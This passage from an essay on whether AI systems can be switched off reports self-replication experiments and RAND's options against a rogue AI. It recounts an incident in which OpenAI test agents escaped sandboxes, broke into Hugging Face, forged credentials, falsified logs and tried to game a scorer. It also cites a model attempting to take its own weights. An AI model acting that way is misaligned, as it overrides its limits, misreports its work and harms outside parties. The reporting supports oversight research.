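Opus 4.6 was released nine months after Opus 4. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33% to 15%, and the largest Qwen model's falls from 19% to 7%. But refusals offer little protection with open-weight models like Qwen, because anyone with the weights can remove the safety training.

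The Qwen models copied their own weights, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so the experimenters had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. Opus 4.6's 81% therefore measures how well it can break into a weakly protected server and set up another company's model, not whether it could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

The experimenters also supplied much of what an escaping AI would have to find. They told the agent where the target was and made sure the target had the accelerators and disk space for the copy. Each target had one simple security flaw and stored its login details where a successful intruder could read them. The targets had no web application firewalls, limits on repeated requests, intrusion detection or the kind of security software that companies install on their machines. The agents did not have to search the internet for a target, so the experiment did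 not test the stage that Air and colleagues consider the bottleneck.

The researchers tested whether copies could make further copies. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, and its copies succeeded in 9% against the second and 6% against the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The four machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, but the researchers had rented them all and set each to point to the next.

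Low success rates are less reassuring if an AI can keep trying. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released a worm, a program that spreads by itself, into an isolated virtual network. It used a language model that runs on a single graphics processor. Individual attacks often failed, but the worm's copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attack worked. At a success rate of 6%, 50 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, each failed attempt also gives defenders a chance to notice the attack.

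*Signals in the Noise*, published a month after the Palisade results, still states that current agents cannot replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. It relies on a 2025 assessment by the UK AI Security Institute. Palisade's results do not contradict this claim, because the experimenters supplied the target and removed the defences. But Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so Palisade's success rates probably understate what the best models can do now.

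In all the Palisade runs, the AI had been instructed to copy a model. Air and colleagues write that the UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts, even as success on its own self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The commentary *On the loose* notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did not copy their weights or seek other hardware.

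Some tests of unprompted copying are hard to interpret. In one scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an automated process regularly shuts down parts of the deployed services to free up resources. An agent that adds copies could be trying to preserve itself, but a good engineer might also add copies to keep a service available.

AI companies have meanwhile given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally listed it among the capabilities that would require stricter safeguards, downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from that list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, and capabilities in that category do not delay a model's release.

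### What people could do after an escape

An escaped AI on a known machine is fairly easy to stop if the owner cooperates. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the opposite extreme, an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. Vermeer, who works at the American research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and AI tools that fight the rogue AI. He gives no numerical probabilities but sets out what would have to be true for each to work.

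A nuclear warhead exploded in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. The pulse is strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar shielding. The attack could cripple the power grid, which people also depend on, and other nuclear states might take it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the conditions for success may be extremely unlikely to all hold. He writes that if people know where the AI is running, cutting the power there would probably be better.

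Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate, but would not remove them. Physically disconnecting it is impractical because networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Vermeer considers the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, an easier target. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep much of it working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A shutdown would also harm finance, public safety and much other infrastructure, and people would have to organise the hunt for the remaining copies of the AI without the internet.

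Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. One kind would spread across computers and use up the resources the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter would have to be capable enough to win and stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict. It would have the advantage in hardware, since its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to use whatever machines it could find. Vermeer is still less confident than LeCun was in 2019 that a specialised defender would win.

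He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that prevention and advance planning matter most. This applies to the extreme case he chose, in which the AI can survive without people to maintain its hardware, as no current AI can. Colgan and colleagues argue that a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that people can identify. Even then, finding the right machines may be difficult.

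Exercises suggest how people might respond, though their outcomes depend on what the organisers and players assume. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players acting as senior US security officials faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, written by a participant, describes another exercise, in Washington, in which the players unplugged all the servers in the world. This took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, so they judged that they had lost. An AI that capable might not fit on a few ordinary computers, but the delay is a realistic problem. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast and flexible containment measures in advance,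 and that governments help keep model weights secure.

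## Would people notice in time and agree to switch it off?

An off switch can fail even if the AI never resists. People have to detect the problem, decide to act and carry out the shutdown before the harm is done. If detection takes two days, the decision one day and the shutdown six hours, the switch helps against a harm that takes a week to unfold but not against one that takes three days.

An AI that acts fast is even harder to stop if it is also hard to notice. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut calls speed and imperceptibility two sides of the same coin, since noticing early can make up for reacting slowly, and vice versa. Growth that feeds on itself leaves little room for noticing late or reacting slowly. Suppose a program keeps doubling the number of computers it controls, and people notice it at 1% of the size at which they can no longer stop it. They then have between six and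 seven doublings left (2^6.6 is about 100), which is most of a week if each doubling takes a day, but less than seven hours if each takes an hour. Noticing the program at 0.1% instead adds only 3.3 doublings.

People may not notice what a system is doing, or they may know roughly what it is doing and see no reason to stop it. Both happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

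OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got around both restrictions by misusing Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

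| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
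| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

The alert at OpenAI came almost eight days after the first command on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, so detection accounts for about 97% of the delay. By then the agents had long finished with Hugging Face, whose source code they had downloaded within 33 hours of the first command. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police without knowing who was responsible. On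 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

During the last five and a half hours, agents inside OpenAI's network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

Staff had known since 27 June that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, so late detection is only part of the explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its new models properly during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move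 quickly so the models could come out on time. Bengio's answer mentions this kind of human incentive.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for a mundane reason, to learn how the automated scorer for their tasks worked so that they could trick it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 records of agents' work together with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out how to calculate the flags, but believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, and the agents could have passed by submitting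 the flags they had.

Some agents agreed to experiments that could end their own runs, to gain information for the others, so a wish to stay on does not explain the attack. The agents also tried to make their conduct harder to see. In about 7% of the records, METR found falsified entries that made an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. All the cases it found were small tests meant to fool the scorer, but investigators rely on the same records.

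Whether the agents would have resisted a shutdown is a separate question, and the case provides little evidence about it. OpenAI's account of the response mentions no resistance when staff stopped the runs. METR cannot confirm this because its investigation covered events only up to 13 July, six days before the order.

Stopping the runs also did not undo what the agents had done. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator access to Artifactory with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the main model's family, but six days later they found one more version still in use on OpenAI's own systems. There was no sign that the model was hiding.

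OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Even if staff had responded only as fast as they did on 19 July, they could have begun stopping the runs over 18 hours before the agents got in. The estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident. It also assumes staff would have acted on the alert, and on 27 June they did not act on one.

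In defense of the off switch, people did stop the agents, and Booth notes that the immediate consequences were limited. But the delay would have mattered much more if the agents had broken into a hospital or a power grid.

### Who has to agree

The people an AI endangers often can't switch it off. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off.

Suppose shutting a system down costs its operator $10 million, and leaving it running will cause $1 billion of harm if an alarm is genuine. For society, shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 1%. An operator that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm will wait until the chance exceeds 10%. Between 1% and 10%, the operator has a financial reason to keep running a system that everyone else would be better off without. Laws that make operators pay for the damage narrow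 this gap, though no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

Dependence on AI makes agreement even harder, and Sourbut notes that this is especially true when the danger is ambiguous. In 2023 he predicted that dependence would be the first of his six obstacles to matter. He expected the pressure to keep AI running to come perhaps as much from emotional attachment and concern for AI systems' welfare as from economic need. He thought such concern was probably misplaced for near-future AI, but granted that nobody knows.

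The reaction to GPT-4o's removal supports the point about attachment. Many ChatGPT users had grown fond of its warm manner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users protested, some saying they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite renewed protests.

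Users' attachment therefore delayed the withdrawal of GPT-4o by about six months, even though the model did nothing to protect itself. But OpenAI was replacing an old product and had little to lose by giving way. We can't tell from this episode whether it would have given way if it had believed that GPT-4o was about to cause a disaster. OpenAI did eventually withdraw the model, which shows that a determined company can outlast its users' objections.

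Economic dependence may be harder to overcome than attachment. A sceptic can answer that companies and governments do withdraw products that people rely on. In March 2019, aviation authorities worldwide grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, although many airlines depended on it. But this was more than four months after the first crash, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators who need a second accident to convince them will act too late if the first is a catastrophe.

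AI companies have also stopped systems at their own expense. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* says the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of unwanted behaviour, and restored limited access only after adding safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped using the main model involved and paused some of the training of models it meant to release, which it says caused significant costs and delays. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure. These pauses are good evidence that a company will accept losses for safety, but weaker evidence that it would switch off a system people depend on, because they delayed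 OpenAI's own research and took no service away from its customers.

People also give up a product more readily if they have a replacement, as GPT-4o's users did. Sourbut therefore recommends either avoiding dependence on unproven systems or planning how to relieve the harm a shutdown would cause. A hospital that regularly practises working without its AI can reasonably switch it off on weaker evidence of danger.

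### Making a shutdown easier to order

OpenAI's new rules deal with the hesitation of 27 June. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, the activity continued unless someone made the case for stopping it. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If it meets both targets, the pause should come within about an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July.

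The company is also building tools to end tests automatically if the people on call do not respond, and to stop all work of a particular kind at once. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. This would remove the delay while people decide, and the chance for a manager to put a release date first. However, automatic shutdowns will sometimes interrupt harmless work, and a company that finds this too expensive can raise the threshold for triggering them. None of these measures helps if the monitoring misses the problem, as it still sometimes does.

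A more selective switch makes it easier to decide to shut an agent down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft that lets an operator stop a single request, one agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs. An operator who can stop one suspicious agent without interrupting thousands of others has less reason to wait for proof. But the method works only if the agent depends on credentials that the operator controls, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found other people's credentials on the internet.

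All these switches belong to the operator. A 2024 proposal by CNAS, an American think tank, would build a switch into the hardware. According to Axios, AI chips would run only with a valid licence, so withholding the licence would cut off an AI's computing power. In principle, this could stop copies of a stolen or open-weight model on machines whose owners refuse to cooperate.

Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip included the mechanism, and chips sold without it would keep working. If the licences relied on secret keys, anyone who stole them could issue licences. OpenAI's agents did something similar on 13 July, when they stole a signing key from Artifactory and used it to forge administrator credentials. Governments would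 also have to agree on who may withhold a licence, and many would be reluctant to let a foreign power switch off their data centres.

### Legal rights for AI

A working off switch doesn't help if the law forbids people to use it. In a December 2025 interview with the *Guardian*, Bengio opposed giving AI systems legal rights because people might then no longer be allowed to shut them down, an ability he wanted society to keep.

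This is consistent with the FAQ, since people should avoid further weakening a safeguard that is already difficult to use. Legal rights, which Sourbut's list already includes as a form of defence, would add another obstacle. They would also give operators a reason not to order a shutdown, since an operator who did might have to answer for it in court.

Others have since taken up the argument. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues that AI systems are not conscious and that granting them rights would make them much harder to contain. His *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) criticises Anthropic for training its model Claude on a document that leaves open whether Claude's interests matter morally. He fears that an AI trained this way will act as though it were entitled to freedom. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) also reject personhood for AI. They think today's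 systems are unlikely to be conscious, and argue that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood.

Someone who favours protections for AI can agree that people need an off-switch but dispute that AI rights would forbid using it. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer Bengio by name. They suppose that some future AI has a right to continued existence and ask how American law would weigh this against people's right to protection from catastrophe. Permanent deletion might be hard to justify, but they conclude that the law would allow reversible suspension in almost every case relevant to safety. The operator would stop the AI and store its weights and current state, and the suspension would be subject to periodic or continual review of whether it is still necessary.

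Suspending an AI is nearly as safe as deleting it, provided that nobody steals or restarts the stored copy. But a hearing held before the suspension could easily take longer than the 33 hours OpenAI's agents took to get hold of Hugging Face's source code. The law would therefore have to let operators suspend the AI first and justify it afterwards, much as police can arrest a suspect before a trial. Even then, people who had come to regard the AI as a friend or a person might hesitate to suspend it.
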